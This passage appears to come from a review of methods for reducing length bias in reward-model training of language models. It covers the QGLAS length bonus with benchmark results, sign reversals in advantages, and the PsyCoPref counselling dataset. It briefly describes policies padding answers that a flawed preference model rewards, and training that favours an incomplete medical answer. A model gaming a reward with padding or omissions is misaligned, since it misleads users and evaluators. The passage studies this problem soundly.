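The factor h is zero for every answer with a negative advantage and for every answer longer than the average length of the positive-advantage answers. For the rest, h grows as the answer gets shorter and reaches 1 at half that average length. The correction never lowers an answer's advantage or changes its sign.

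The size of the bonus depends on how close the good answers are in quality. With s as the gap between the group's best score and its 25th percentile, and t as the spread of scores among answers with a positive advantage, the main setting is

λ = s × (0.3 + 0.3 × (1 − t/s))

In the example, s is 0.075 and t is 0.02, which makes λ about 0.04. The two good answers average 160 words. The 120-word answer is a quarter shorter than that, so its h is 0.5 and its bonus is about 0.02.

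Weng and colleagues trained two language models on 13,000 open-ended prompts, using scores from a Skywork preference model. They compared QGLAS with two earlier methods, GR³ and GRLC, that build length into the score. The results below are averages over three benchmarks, which cover precise instructions, hard prompts and creative writing.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, score | Qwen3-4B, tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash, score | GLM-4.7-Flash, tokens |
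|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
| Quality only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
| GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
| GRLC | 29.1 | 2,877 | 54.8 | 4,935 |
| QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

QGLAS cut length by about 32% and kept 98% to 102% of the improvement from quality-only training, whereas the earlier methods kept 68% to 76%. Length was measured in tokens, including the models' hidden reasoning, so the cuts don't show how much shorter the visible answers became. Stronger settings lost quality, and at a 46% cut QGLAS kept only 74% of the improvement.

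The researchers also tested whether changes in the sign of advantages were the problem. On stored answers, GR³ reversed the sign of 11.7% of advantages when scores were fine-grained, but only 0.3% when scores were reduced to pass or fail. The rate was highest, at 18.6%, when scores came from a rubric, which suggests a risk in combining a length penalty with a medical rubric. When they trained with GR³ but set every reversed advantage to zero, the share of the improvement that survived rose from 76% to 87% at about the same length.

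Adapting the bonus mattered too. With a fixed bonus, no signs changed, but only 82% of the improvement survived.

QGLAS depends on correct quality scores. Weng and colleagues state this assumption and treat repairing a bad score as a separate problem. For example, on one of their benchmarks, GLM-4.7-Flash's accuracy on precise instructions fell from 53.0 to 40.1 after quality-only training, and QGLAS did not restore it (39.0). If a preference model rewards padding, a padded answer will have a positive advantage that QGLAS will not remove. QGLAS also would not repair the penalty on wordy answers that Fein and colleagues found in Skywork models.

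In a medical setting, the most likely failure is the one in the second row of the invented table. The preference model barely lowers the score of the good answer that lacks the pregnancy warning, so the two good answers score almost the same. QGLAS favours the shorter answer when scores are nearly equal, so training encourages the incomplete answer as strongly as the complete one. Scores from a physician's rubric would separate the two answers more clearly and shrink the shorter answer's bonus. Weng and colleagues tried a rubric, with a language model as the grader, and kept 99% of the improvement with answers 28% shorter. But their prompts were about writing, instructions and everyday decisions, and no expert graded the results.

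### Preferences collected in the field

Developers can train a preference model on preferences from the field where they will use it, instead of adjusting a general one. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) did this for counselling in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, using the PsyCoPref dataset. Experts in social work and psychiatry helped write seven principles for a good reply to a client, including empathy, safety, clarity and conciseness, and support for the client's autonomy.

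The researchers collected 26,483 client messages and had four language models, drawn from a pool of 20, reply to each. GPT-4o rated every reply from 1 to 5 on each principle, and the researchers averaged these ratings to get the reply's overall score. They then paired replies whose scores differed by at least one point, which produced 34,329 pairs for training and 2,324 for testing.

The labels are therefore GPT-4o's, but two professional psychotherapists checked a sample of 200 pairs. They agreed with each other on 174 pairs. One matched the labels on 184 and the other on 170. This agreement is good, partly because pairs with similar scores were excluded.

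General preference models did worse on the test pairs than a model trained on PsyCoPref. An older Skywork model with 8 billion parameters chose the preferred reply 57.9% of the time, and a 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia did so 87.3% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on PsyCoPref reached 97.8%. Much of that gain may come from learning GPT-4o's way of scoring, since GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test pairs. Adding PsyCoPref to a general dataset slightly raised accuracy on RewardBench, which tests general performance, from 86.6% to 87.2%.

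Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the preferred replies in their pairs were longer, and they didn't test how padding affects the preference model's score. They looked at length only in the replies of the trained policy models. Their best one, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o in 87% of comparisons with no length limit and in 77% when its replies had to match the length of GPT-4o's. A version trained by plain direct preference optimisation fell from 73% to 49% at equal length. GPT-4o judged all of these comparisons, but the psychotherapists compared 200 pairs of replies themselves. They preferred the best model on nearly every principle, but found its replies less clear than GPT-4o's when it had no length limit, which the researchers attributed to the longer replies.

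These results suggest that training on PsyCoPref rewards length to some extent, but they don't show whether the extra text is padding. A longer reply to a distressed client may acknowledge more of what she wrote, which the principles reward, or it may repeat the same sympathy in different words. Comparing the word counts of the chosen and rejected replies would be a simple first check, and a filler test like Soumik's could follow.

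Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights of PsyCoPref's seven principles should ideally vary with the clinical case. Brevity is one part of one principle, and it counts the same whether a client writes about poor sleep or self-harm. Even data from within a field can therefore reflect a single rule about length, although clients need very different replies.
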